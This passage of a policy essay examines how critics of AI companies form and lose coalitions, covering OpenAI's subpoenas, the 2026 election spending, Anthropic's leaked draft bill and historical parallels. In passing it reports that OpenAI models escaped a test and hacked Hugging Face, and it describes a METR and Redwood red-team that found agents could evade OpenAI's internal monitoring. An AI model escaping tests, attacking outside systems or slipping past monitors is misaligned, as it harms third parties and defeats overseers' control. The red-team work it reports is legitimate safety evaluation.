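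One recipient was Encode, a safety group that had campaigned for SB 53, the AI safety law that California passed in 2025. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in early August OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) describes how a man brought legal documents to Tyler Johnston's home on 19 August. Johnston is the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which had published a 50-page report on how OpenAI had changed since its nonprofit days. According to The Decoder, OpenAI demanded all of the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers, among others.

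Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the subpoenas were a routine part of the Musk case. He said Encode had sided with Musk early on, and OpenAI wanted to find out whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only submitted comments on how to harmonise the bill with other standards. However, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law OpenAI opposed. It reports that the company asked California to strengthen the law in August 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

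Kwon's explanation fits some of the demands better than others. If Musk had been secretly paying a group to attack OpenAI, the company's lawyers would have had good reason to ask for its funding records. It is harder to see why they needed everything the Midas Project had told journalists and lawmakers. A lawyer might reply that messages can reveal coordination that financial records do not, and that first requests are often broad. Even so, answering a broad request is a serious burden for an organisation with one employee.

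This makes the demands look excessive, but it does not show that OpenAI sent them to silence anyone. Facebook admitted hiring Definers partly to discredit a campaign, but OpenAI has made no such admission. The best-known recipients also kept speaking publicly. Calvin described his experience in a widely shared post on X, Johnston told his story to reporters, and Encode later signed the September 2026 letter.

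OpenAI's restructuring went ahead with conditions. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said that his office had investigated for a year and a half and obtained concessions to protect OpenAI's charitable assets and ensure that it would prioritise safety (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). CalMatters reports that OpenAI agreed to place roughly a quarter of its assets in a nonprofit.

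### Grants in the same period

On 3 December 2025 OpenAI's foundation announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 nonprofits, an average of about $195,000 each. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) describes recipients that train young people for technology jobs, support veterans' mental health and teach people about AI. The grants were OpenAI's largest gifts to outside groups so far, but came to about 0.03% of the foundation's roughly $130 billion stake in the company.

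The timing of the subpoenas and the grants does not by itself show that OpenAI planned them together to punish its critics and reward everyone else. The subpoenas went to groups that had criticised OpenAI, while many of the grants went to community organisations that may never have taken a position on AI policy. A foundation that large would also be expected to give money away. Evidence of a plan might be an internal document linking the two, or a critic that received a grant and then went quiet.

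If OpenAI later asked its grantees to testify for or against a bill, they would face the kind of pressure that the NAACP's Florida conference felt from its utility donor, even if nobody at OpenAI had planned this when awarding the grants.

### Rival political groups and the Bores primary

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on both sides of the 2026 elections. According to Gizmodo's *There’s an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C*, Leading the Future, one of the two main networks, started in August 2025 with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. It has received more than $140 million, and its advocacy arm campaigns for a federal framework that would override stricter state laws.

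Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, helped set up a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who favour regulation. Anthropic gave it $20 million. Brockman gave his own money to Leading the Future, while Anthropic contributed as a company, so Anthropic formally has the more direct link to its side's campaign.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI companies to report on their safeguards against catastrophic risks. Leading the Future opposed his original bill but accepted the weaker version that became law.

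Six days before the Democratic primary of 23 June, Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against Bores. Groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million supporting him, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, had pledged another $3.5 million.

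Each side talked a lot about the other's donors. Bores said wealthy AI donors wanted to stop him because he had passed the country's strongest AI safety law. Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, replied that Anthropic, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" were trying to send Bores to Congress. Another candidate, Jack Schlossberg, told Bores he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Anthropic's money helped Bores answer the attacks but also made them more believable.

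The primary was a poor test of whether voters wanted AI regulation because Bores's main rival, Micah Lasher, had also supported the RAISE Act. Carson said of the two men, "We win either way." Leading the Future might have achieved more by frightening legislators elsewhere, as Bores feared. Larsen said he had joined in because of OpenAI's threats to "make examples" of candidates who wanted regulation, but the money against Bores came from Leading the Future.

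### Attacks over donors

Carson objected to the idea that Public First was a tool of Anthropic. He said it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic contributed. On those figures, Anthropic provided $20 million, or 40%, of the first $50 million. Losing that much would harm Public First, so it has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic. But it had raised most of its money elsewhere.

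The share of money linked to Anthropic may be higher. Gizmodo reported in 2025 that the company's executives and employees would probably contribute to the new network, along with donors loosely tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many people in that movement worry about catastrophic risks from AI and may support regulation for that reason alone, but some also own shares in Anthropic or work with people who do. Public First could answer the charge most easily by publishing a list of its donors, including any who own shares in AI companies.

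The same questions apply to Leading the Future, since some of its donors' companies would have to comply with the laws it opposes. But if the RAISE Act's reporting rules are useful, support from a competitor of OpenAI doesn't make them less useful.

### The Massachusetts split

Companies also disagree about individual bills. A Massachusetts Senate proposal would require large AI developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess whether their models pose catastrophic risks. The proposal put Anthropic at odds with other large companies, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

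A rule requiring three outside assessments a year can cost one company much more than another. If each assessment costs $5 million, a developer that already pays for two a year would spend another $5 million, while one that pays for none would spend $15 million. The first developer could sincerely believe in outside testing and also like that the law would burden its rivals more.

Critics who want independent evaluations have good reason to accept help from such a company. It has lobbyists and technical staff, and its support makes it harder for other companies to say the rule is impossible to follow. But the company may not help with the next bill if that bill would cost it more than it would cost its rivals. Anthropic put its safety allies in this position in October 2026.

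### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published details of a confidential draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it reflected proposals the company had promoted since June.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.

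If evaluators found that a model could teach someone to make a dangerous virus but knew of nobody trying to make one, the developer could argue that the risk was foreseeable but not imminent. The government could not use this power if a chatbot worsened mental illness in thousands of people, because the harm would not come from any of the listed sources.

Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine companies and their models. If they found an imminent risk of the listed kinds, they would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to report it. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but an evaluator who hoped for more work would still have a reason to be lenient. The draft would also override some state AI laws, although the signatories of the September letter had insisted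 that states stay free to go further.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judges Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Anthropic has long said that leading the industry lets it press for strong rules in Washington, but Hashim thought the draft put its business interests first. He links to criticism from Bores, who objected to the bill despite Anthropic's help in the primary.

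Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that policymakers had wanted to see the company's proposals written as a bill. He said the draft left out some things the company wants in law, partly because they were too new to turn into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what to pass and may set the starting point for later bargaining. In 2009, Joe Romm had made a similar complaint about the USCAP blueprint.

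*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 20 October Anthropic had said it would revise the draft. The quick response suggests that the company cares about its reputation among safety advocates, which gives them some influence over it. But they could use that influence only because someone leaked the text. If it had stayed confidential, congressional offices might have started working from it before any safety group could object.

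If OpenAI had circulated the same draft, many safety advocates would probably have assumed it wanted to prevent stronger regulation. Anthropic's past support for regulation makes that motive less likely in its case, though far from impossible, but the clauses would have the same effect either way.

| Dispute | OpenAI and its executives | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Adam's Law | Negotiated over the text, then supported it | Negotiated an exemption |
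| 2026 elections | OpenAI's president helped fund Leading the Future | Gave $20 million to Public First |
| State or federal rules | Favoured a national approach in 2025, then helped shape state laws in 2026 | Backed state regulation early, then drafted a federal bill that would override some state laws |

A child-safety group would have found OpenAI the more useful partner on Adam's Law in August 2026, but a group that wanted more legislators like Bores would have preferred Anthropic in June. Neither company's reputation would have been a reliable guide, so a group has to judge each proposal's text and each payment separately.

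### Arguments for and against working with the companies

Companies have information that critics cannot get elsewhere. An outsider can test a public chatbot, but would need access to a company's systems to find out whether it can detect misbehaviour by its internal AI agents.

The evaluation organisation METR described such a test in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026). Two researchers, one from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring with deep access to the company. They found gaps that outside protest would not have revealed. An agent could avoid the monitoring in several ways, and when testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI says it now monitors all such training for models at least as capable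 as GPT-6 Astra.

METR published its criticisms, so cooperating with OpenAI did not keep it quiet in this case. But the test needed OpenAI's consent, and a company can refuse the next one or choose evaluators it expects to be friendlier. Facebook's election research had a similar weakness. The Massachusetts proposal would not let companies refuse, but they would still hire their own evaluators.

On 8 October 2026, about a week before the Anthropic draft leaked, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio argued in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that safety-minded staff should quit the leading developers. Others think such people do more good by staying, and much depends on who would replace them.

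Suppose a company employs a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities. If she leaves and a less careful person takes her job, the company becomes slightly less safe. If nobody suitable replaces her, the company may have to delay a release or go ahead with less testing. She may also be helping the company recruit other cautious people and reassure lawmakers, and it would lose that help when she left. After leaving, she could advise a regulator or criticise her old employer more freely, but she would soon know less about its newest models.

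Bengio's advice applies less directly to outside groups, which have their own leaders and can often publish what they like. Common Sense Media worked with OpenAI in January and still signed a letter demanding binding rules in September. The greater risk was to its allies, because Bennett and his colleagues had no part in the January negotiations but would have had to live with a ballot measure they could not easily change.

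## When coalitions of unlike critics hold: the cases compared

Unions and conservative governors agree on very little, but in July 2025 both helped defeat a ban on state AI laws. Six months later, Common Sense Media's deal with OpenAI angered child-safety groups that shared most of its aims. How much critics agree is therefore a poor guide to whether they will stay together. The table compares seven disputes over chemicals, energy and social media.

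| Dispute | Company strategy | Wedge issue | Separate deal possible? | Funding disclosed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics law, 2013–2026 | Backed a compromise bill that EDF also supported | Preemption | Yes | No known company payment | Split, then reunited |
| Climate bill, 2007–2010 | Negotiated through USCAP while trade associations fought the bill | Free permits, offsets and help for coal | Yes | USCAP's membership was public; the oil industry's part in the rallies was less so | Split |
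| Chesapeake and the Sierra Club, 2007–2012 | Gifts to a campaign against coal | Fracking | Yes, with the national office | Not until 2012 | Split, then mostly reunited |
| Utilities and civil-rights groups, from 2013 | Donations, and an argument that rooftop solar costs poorer customers money | Credits for solar power | Yes, chapter by chapter | Often not | Split; Florida's NAACP conference later changed sides |
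| Energy Transfer and Greenpeace, 2016–2026 | Lawsuit | Disruptive protest | Hardly | Not at issue | Held, at least in public |
| Facebook, 2017–2020 | Met civil-rights groups while a consultant attacked critics' funding | New content rules or a break-up | Yes | Freedom from Facebook hid its main donor until November 2018 | Held |
| Children online, 2022–2026 | Meta promoted age checks by app stores | Free speech and age checks | Yes | Not until a news report in 2025 | Split |

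Some critics could have made a separate deal in six of the seven disputes, and the critics split in five of those six. But most disputes give some critics a chance to settle, so knowing that a deal is possible does little to predict which coalitions will survive an offer. The wedge issue doesn't predict this any better. Preemption divided the toxics campaigners in 2013, when the bill also gave the EPA new powers, but it united critics of AI companies in 2025, when the moratorium gave them nothing in return.

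### How coalitions form and last

In *Social movement coalitions*, Van Dyke and Amos (2017) reviewed the research and found five things that affect whether a coalition forms: ties between people, how the organisations are run, compatible beliefs, the political situation and resources.

Personal ties do much to determine which groups join a coalition. One cited study found that past joint projects and the connections of five activists explained which groups joined Win Without War, a coalition against the US war in Iraq. In Berlin, feminist organisations never joined a strike by day-care workers, partly because nobody inside those organisations had links to the strikers and could argue their case. Groups with professional leaders and a clear division of labour also join more readily, since they can spare someone for meetings. A poor group has good reason to pool resources, but coalition work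 takes money and staff time, and coalitions form more often when both are plentiful.

*Lobbying coalitions and their determinants*, a later review of 80 political science articles by Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano, likewise found that compatible beliefs make groups more likely to join coalitions, as does the prominence of the issue. It found only mixed support for the idea that coalitions are a "weapon of the weak", because strong groups often join them too.

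Levi and Murphy (2006), in *Coalitions of Contention*, studied both successful and failed attempts to form coalitions around the 1999 Seattle protests against the World Trade Organization. They found that shared interests and a shared way of describing the problem were necessary but not sufficient. Each organisation's representatives also had to expect a benefit from pooling resources, and they had to make believable promises to deliver what they had offered and to settle the quarrels that were bound to come up. According to Dissent's *Not Your Parents’ Protest*, the Seattle protesters were united by a belief that global corporations were the main threat, although they disagreed about how to respond.

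Three studies that Van Dyke and Amos summarise show why simple advice about unity can mislead. The sociologist Jeffrey Haydu (2012) studied the late nineteenth-century campaign for clean food. Western farmers joined because they feared big business in the East. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union thought impure food led people to drink, and the National Consumers' League thought women had a duty to protect their households. Haydu concluded that these different reasons made a broader coalition possible. Searching for one common message might therefore have made the coalition smaller.

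Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas (2011) found that an American antiwar coalition broke up after the Democrats won the White House. Many of its Democratic supporters had seen Republican leadership as the problem, and they stopped taking part even though the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan continued.

Brian Obach (1999) studied the Wisconsin Labor Environmental Network, which lasted ten years with the help of union-supplied staff and communications. It collapsed after those resources declined, though ideological differences and poor communication also played a part. While it lasted, its members had begun to support one another on issues where they had never taken a position, so losing the staff also stopped the groups from growing closer.

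### Which coalitions get what they ask for

Researchers disagree about whether groups win more often by working together. In *Power to the Partners*, Dwidar (2025) cites five studies that found a positive link between coalitions and policy results, and four that found no link or a negative one. For her own project, she followed more than 20,000 organisations and 1,700 coalitions that campaigned for social, racial and economic justice in the United States.

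Coalitions rarely publish membership lists, so Dwidar identified coalitions from the comments that organisations send to federal agencies. An agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and then issues a final version. Dwidar treated the groups that co-signed a comment as a coalition. She then used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much of the comment's wording appeared in the final rule.

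A comment and a final rule might match only because both quote the proposed rule. In an earlier study of about 350 rules, Dwidar removed such quotations by hand from roughly 225 comments. The new scores closely matched the old ones (correlation of about 0.92), as she explained in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019).

That study, Dwidar's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021), found that agencies favoured comments from coalitions of different kinds of organisation, such as a company working with a civil-liberties group. Coalitions that combined Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning groups had no such advantage. Size, money and a lack of public attention to the rule also helped. *Power to the Partner* (Dwidar 2022), an early draft of the book, adds that having some diversity matters more than having a lot. A coalition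 of 20 environmental groups might gain more from its first union than from its fifth.

Dwidar told the Niskanen Center that the effects of organisational diversity were "really striking". Her summary for organisers, Convergence's *Winning Coalitions Have the Right Kinds of Differences*, says that coalitions representing many communities are "significantly more successful" than uniform ones, but gives no figure for the difference. *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (2021) examined advocacy for people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once, such as poor women of colour. It found that money and diverse membership predicted influence, but lobbying as a coalition did not by itself.

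Shared wording is a clever but imperfect measure. If a coalition asks that "companies must report serious accidents within three days" and the final rule says "within ninety days", most of the sentence matches, but the coalition has lost the point it cared about. An agency may also have already planned to use similar language.

The results may not carry over to Congress either. An agency official can adopt a good paragraph no matter who sent it, but a senator has to cast a vote that constituents and party leaders will notice. Republican governors and activists were in a better position to turn Republican senators against the AI moratorium than another civil-liberties group would have been. Bipartisan membership probably matters more in Congress than in Dwidar's data.

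### A shared threat

The critics of AI companies in 2025 and the toxics campaigners in 2026 each united against a proposal that they all thought was worse than existing law. Van Dyke and Amos report many similar cases. In Cleveland, for example, chapters of the National Organization for Women that had divided along class lines came together when opponents of abortion tried to close local clinics.

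Florida's dispute over solar power shows that a shared threat does not always unite the people it affects. The state's NAACP conference supported weaker efficiency goals that were likely to hurt poorer households as well as disappoint environmental groups. People unite against a threat only if they recognise it, and a company that can persuade one group that the danger comes from somewhere else may not need to answer the others.

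A serious problem also differs from a threatening proposal because critics who are worried about the same problem must still agree on a remedy. EDF and Greenpeace both feared climate change in 2009 but could not agree on what to do about it. Similarly, groups fought over the Kids Online Safety Act even though most of them thought social media companies treated children badly.

A coalition that forms against a threat may have little to do once it has won. Kretschmer observes in *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements* that victories often expose disagreements that people could ignore during the campaign. After the moratorium failed, its opponents turned to different AI bills or to none. The 2016 toxics law, by contrast, made a later coalition easier because it gave both sides of the earlier quarrel something they wanted to keep.

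### A narrow written demand

Stop Hate for Profit, the 2020 boycott of Facebook, had a written list of demands that did not include breaking up the company. Its supporters could back the same demands for different reasons, as in the clean food campaign Haydu studied.

The USCAP blueprint was also written down, and in far more detail, but BP and ConocoPhillips still left the coalition because of the terms of the House bill. A detailed agreement settles more questions in advance, but it also gives each member more to object to when Congress changes the terms.

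The toxics coalition had a different problem. Its members had agreed on their goals, but the 2013 bill meant they had to decide what compromise they would accept. A group can want safety data on every chemical without knowing whether it would give up state laws to get data on half of them. To settle that question, members might need to agree on a minimum as well as a list of goals.

Kretschmer describes a similar argument among American peace groups in the early 1980s. Organisers of the June 12 Coalition, which was planning protests around a United Nations meeting on disarmament, disagreed over whether to demand only a freeze on nuclear weapons or also address many related injustices. They never fully settled it, but the demonstrations were still enormous. Lobbyists for a bill have less room to disagree than marchers do, because legislators want to know which amendments the lobbyists will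 accept.

Narrowing a coalition's demand also requires some members to sacrifice part of what they want. According to a study that Van Dyke and Amos cite, the Ogoni, an indigenous people in Nigeria, played down their main goals of autonomy and indigenous rights and emphasised pollution and economic exploitation to win support from Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and Amnesty International. Any ethics critic who signed the September 2026 letter on advanced AI would have made a similar sacrifice, since the letter left out bias and surveillance.

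### Notice before separate talks

A group may leave a coalition because it fears that another member is about to leave. Suppose two groups each expect 60 points from holding out together. Either can take a separate deal worth 50 points to itself, which would leave the other with 10. Both would rather hold out together. But if one thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is about to sign, holding out is worth only 45 points to it (70% of 60 plus 30% of 10), so it will sign first. Any perceived chance above 20% is enough to break up the coalition.

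This is one reason Levi and Murphy's believable promises matter. If each group trusts the other to give notice before opening talks, the suspicion should fall. But notice would not help if the deal were worth 70 points to one group, because that group would leave even if it were certain its partner would stay.

Facebook's civil-rights audit fits this account fairly well. Other critics knew about the talks and many took part, so nobody had to guess what Color Of Change was discussing. Two years later, Color Of Change organised a boycott with other groups. Openness may not be the main reason the coalition held, because Facebook's attack on Color Of Change had also made a cosy relationship between the two harder.

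The toxics split of 2013 is harder to blame on secrecy. Coalition members could all read and debate the bill, and they still divided over preemption. Earlier warning from EDF might have prevented some bitterness, but it could not have assured a group in Maine that its state law was safe.

The disputes over AI suggest that timing can matter even without a formal rule. Marsha Blackburn's allies objected to her compromise on the moratorium in time to stop it, while Common Sense Media's allies attacked its deal with OpenAI only after the two had announced it. But giving partners notice also has risks. A partner might leak the talks to block a deal that would have helped most of the coalition, and a company might refuse to negotiate with anyone who has promised to tell 20 other organisations.

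### Disclosed and varied funding

Color Of Change could answer the attack over George Soros by pointing to its many other funders, while Freedom from Facebook was an easier target because it kept its funding secret. The secret gifts to the Sierra Club did more damage inside the organisation, among members who opposed fracking.

The Digital Childhood Alliance fits this pattern less well. It seems to have survived the news that Meta was funding it, whereas some organisations left a child-safety coalition in California when they learned that OpenAI was funding it. The difference may lie in what the groups already wanted. Many members of the Digital Childhood Alliance had long favoured parental consent. The organisations in California had endorsed a vague list of priorities, and might reasonably have wondered how OpenAI would use their endorsement.

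Disclosure also cannot prevent splits that have nothing to do with money. No known company payment explains the toxics quarrel, and it would probably have been much the same if everyone had disclosed all their donors.

Varied funding mainly helps a coalition survive. Wisconsin's network of unions and environmentalists depended on union staff, so the whole organisation suffered when union support declined. The Sierra Club could survive without Chesapeake's money, but a group might be unable to refuse a source that provides half its income. ORS Impact's *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025), a review written for a foundation, adds that funding that does not match a coalition's purpose can make its members compete. A large grant for lobbying in Washington, for example, might leave state campaigners arguing over their share.

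### People whom both sides trust

The NAACP's national office helped to change the Florida conference's position on solar power. The national staff belonged to the same organisation as the conference's president and ran an environmental justice programme. An outside environmental group might have found her much harder to persuade, because utility executives were already telling her a different story.

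Van Dyke and Amos write that the importance of such bridge builders to forming coalitions "cannot be overstated". But the same people can make a quarrel worse. Richard Denison had roles at both EDF and the toxics coalition, which gave each organisation a reason to trust him in 2009 but had become a grievance by 2013. A go-between who has to take a side in the dispute may do better to hand the job to someone else.

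When a coalition splits, links between people outside the dispute can limit the damage. Heaney and Rojas (2008), in *Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement*, studied a split between two large antiwar coalitions, United for Peace and Justice and ANSWER. Ties between the former partners weakened, but activists who had stayed out of the quarrel gained opportunities to connect people, and the existing network softened the effects of the split. Something similar may have helped the toxics groups. Within four years of their split, EDF and its former partners were suing over the same EPA rules, which probably made it easier for them to work together in 2026.

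### Agreed roles for cooperation and confrontation

None of the coalitions in the table is known to have agreed in advance which members would negotiate and which would attack. Facebook's critics came closest in practice. Many of the people who negotiated in the audit also campaigned for the boycott, so the company could not satisfy the negotiators and ignore the campaigners.

In the climate dispute, nobody coordinated the inside and outside groups. An agreement might have shifted some of the outside groups' pressure away from the USCAP blueprint and towards BP and ConocoPhillips, but Greenpeace had little reason to help the blueprint's supporters get a slightly better version of a plan it opposed.

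The toxics alliance of 2026 held together without assigning such roles. EDF and Greenpeace USA could sign the same letter because neither wanted a deal on the terms available. Roles matter more when a coalition member is offered a deal worth considering.

A study of 14 protest events, which Van Dyke and Amos cite, found that coalitions turned out more people when one organisation led the planning and the others concentrated on recruiting. It is much easier for groups to agree on who handles logistics than on who negotiates with the company, because the negotiator has to decide when an offer is good enough. The confrontational group then has to stop its campaign or explain why it is carrying on.

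Groups can also divide the work without agreeing to. Kretschmer describes how moderate feminists in Texas won over conservative lawmakers by presenting themselves as enemies of the movement's radicals. This version of the radical flank effect built support for their bill, but the researchers who studied the campaign did not think the tactic should be a movement's first choice. It may work best for a group that does not expect to need the radicals as allies later.

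### Alliances for one vote and lasting organisations

The farmers and temperance campaigners Haydu studied needed very little agreement, but most studies find that compatible beliefs are important. Van Dyke and Amos explain the difference by how closely the groups work together. Loosely compatible beliefs are enough for an occasional alliance, but groups that meet constantly and plan joint events need more in common. ORS Impact (2025) reaches the same view in a separate review of how coalitions form.

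The moratorium's opponents were mostly in a loose alliance. A union and a Republican governor could each lobby senators against the same clause without agreeing on a press release, a budget or any other bill.

Dwidar's evidence seems to favour more formal coalitions. About 45% of the coalitions she describes are informal and come together only once or a few times. She finds that these tend to do worse than coalitions with clear rules for membership, leadership and decisions. But established coalitions may also have more money and experience, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. Patience and technical knowledge also help more in federal rulemaking than in a campaign to stop a vote that is only days away.

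A lasting organisation needs a rule for making decisions. Suppose each of its ten members has a 90% chance of accepting a particular compromise. If they decide independently, there is a 35% chance that all ten will accept it and a 99% chance that at least seven will. USCAP worked by consensus. A two-thirds rule would have let it take firmer positions, but companies that lost a vote might have left sooner.

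Even with a good decision rule, a coalition cannot control members that keep their own leadership. The toxics coalition could decide not to support the 2013 bill, but it could not stop EDF from lobbying for it. It could have controlled who spoke in its name. The Global Health Technologies Coalition, another large alliance, found that members' diverging priorities slowed it down as it grew. According to ORS Impact, its participants recommended agreeing on basic principles early and requiring new members to share them. This might make a coalition smaller but more predictable.

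### Limits of the comparison

Seven disputes are too few to test six conditions properly. Even if each condition were either present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations, and the table could cover at most seven. The disputes are also not independent, since EDF, Greenpeace and Meta each appear in more than one. Deciding whether a coalition "held" takes judgement too, and it is easier to find trust or a narrow demand in a coalition when you already know that it held.

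Splits are much easier to see than cases where a coalition avoided one. A group that quietly rejects a company's offer may never mention it, and its partners may not learn that they were at risk. Suppose companies make offers to 100 coalitions, and 30 of them split. If reporters write about 20 of those splits but only 7 of the 70 coalitions that hold, splits will make up 74% of the published cases, even though only 30% of the coalitions split.

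The academic studies miss some failures too. All the coalitions Dwidar studied had signed a comment, so groups that could not agree on a text are left out. Levi and Murphy are especially useful here because they examine failed attempts in Seattle, although they studied coalitions formed for a single protest, not ones that bargain over a law for years.

Most of the evidence is also American. Of the 80 articles that Pritoni and colleagues reviewed, 41 covered the United States and 25 the European Union, while Canada and Australia had one each. American critics face a Senate where most bills need 60 votes, states that pass many of their own laws, and companies that can spend freely on politics. Preemption would divide critics less in a country without strong regional governments. In a parliament where the governing party can usually pass its bills, critics might gain more from persuading one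 minister than from assembling a broad coalition.

### When groups should split

Some coalitions should break up because their members want different things. Feminists for Life, an anti-abortion group, had worked with the National Organization for Women on equal rights and domestic violence. After the Supreme Court recognised a right to abortion in 1973, the issue became central to the feminist movement, and the group had more and more trouble finding partners. Both sides could have been sincere. They had worked together on questions where they agreed, until one where they disagreed became too important to set aside.

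EFF and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation face a similar difficulty because they disagree over compulsory age checks. To share a platform, one of them would have to campaign for something it believes is wrong, or both would have to avoid the main question in the debate.

It helps to ask whether two groups would still disagree if they knew what a bill would do. In 2013 much of the toxics dispute was about whether Congress would improve the bill and whether the EPA would use its new powers. If everyone had known that the result would be the 2016 law, some opponents might have been more willing to bargain. But even with a perfect forecast, a group in a state with strict chemical laws would have stood to lose more than one in a state with none.

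A split can be the right choice for a coalition even if companies welcome it. In the privacy experiment, two separate groups could win more than one cooperative group could, provided the firms still feared the campaign. A split is more dangerous when the public and legislators think the coalition is still united. Kretschmer argues that groups can part amicably and still work together when it makes sense. EDF could have given up its formal role in the toxics coalition before it lobbied for the 2013 bill. The groups would have disagreed just as much about preemption, but senators would have known whom Denison was speaking for.
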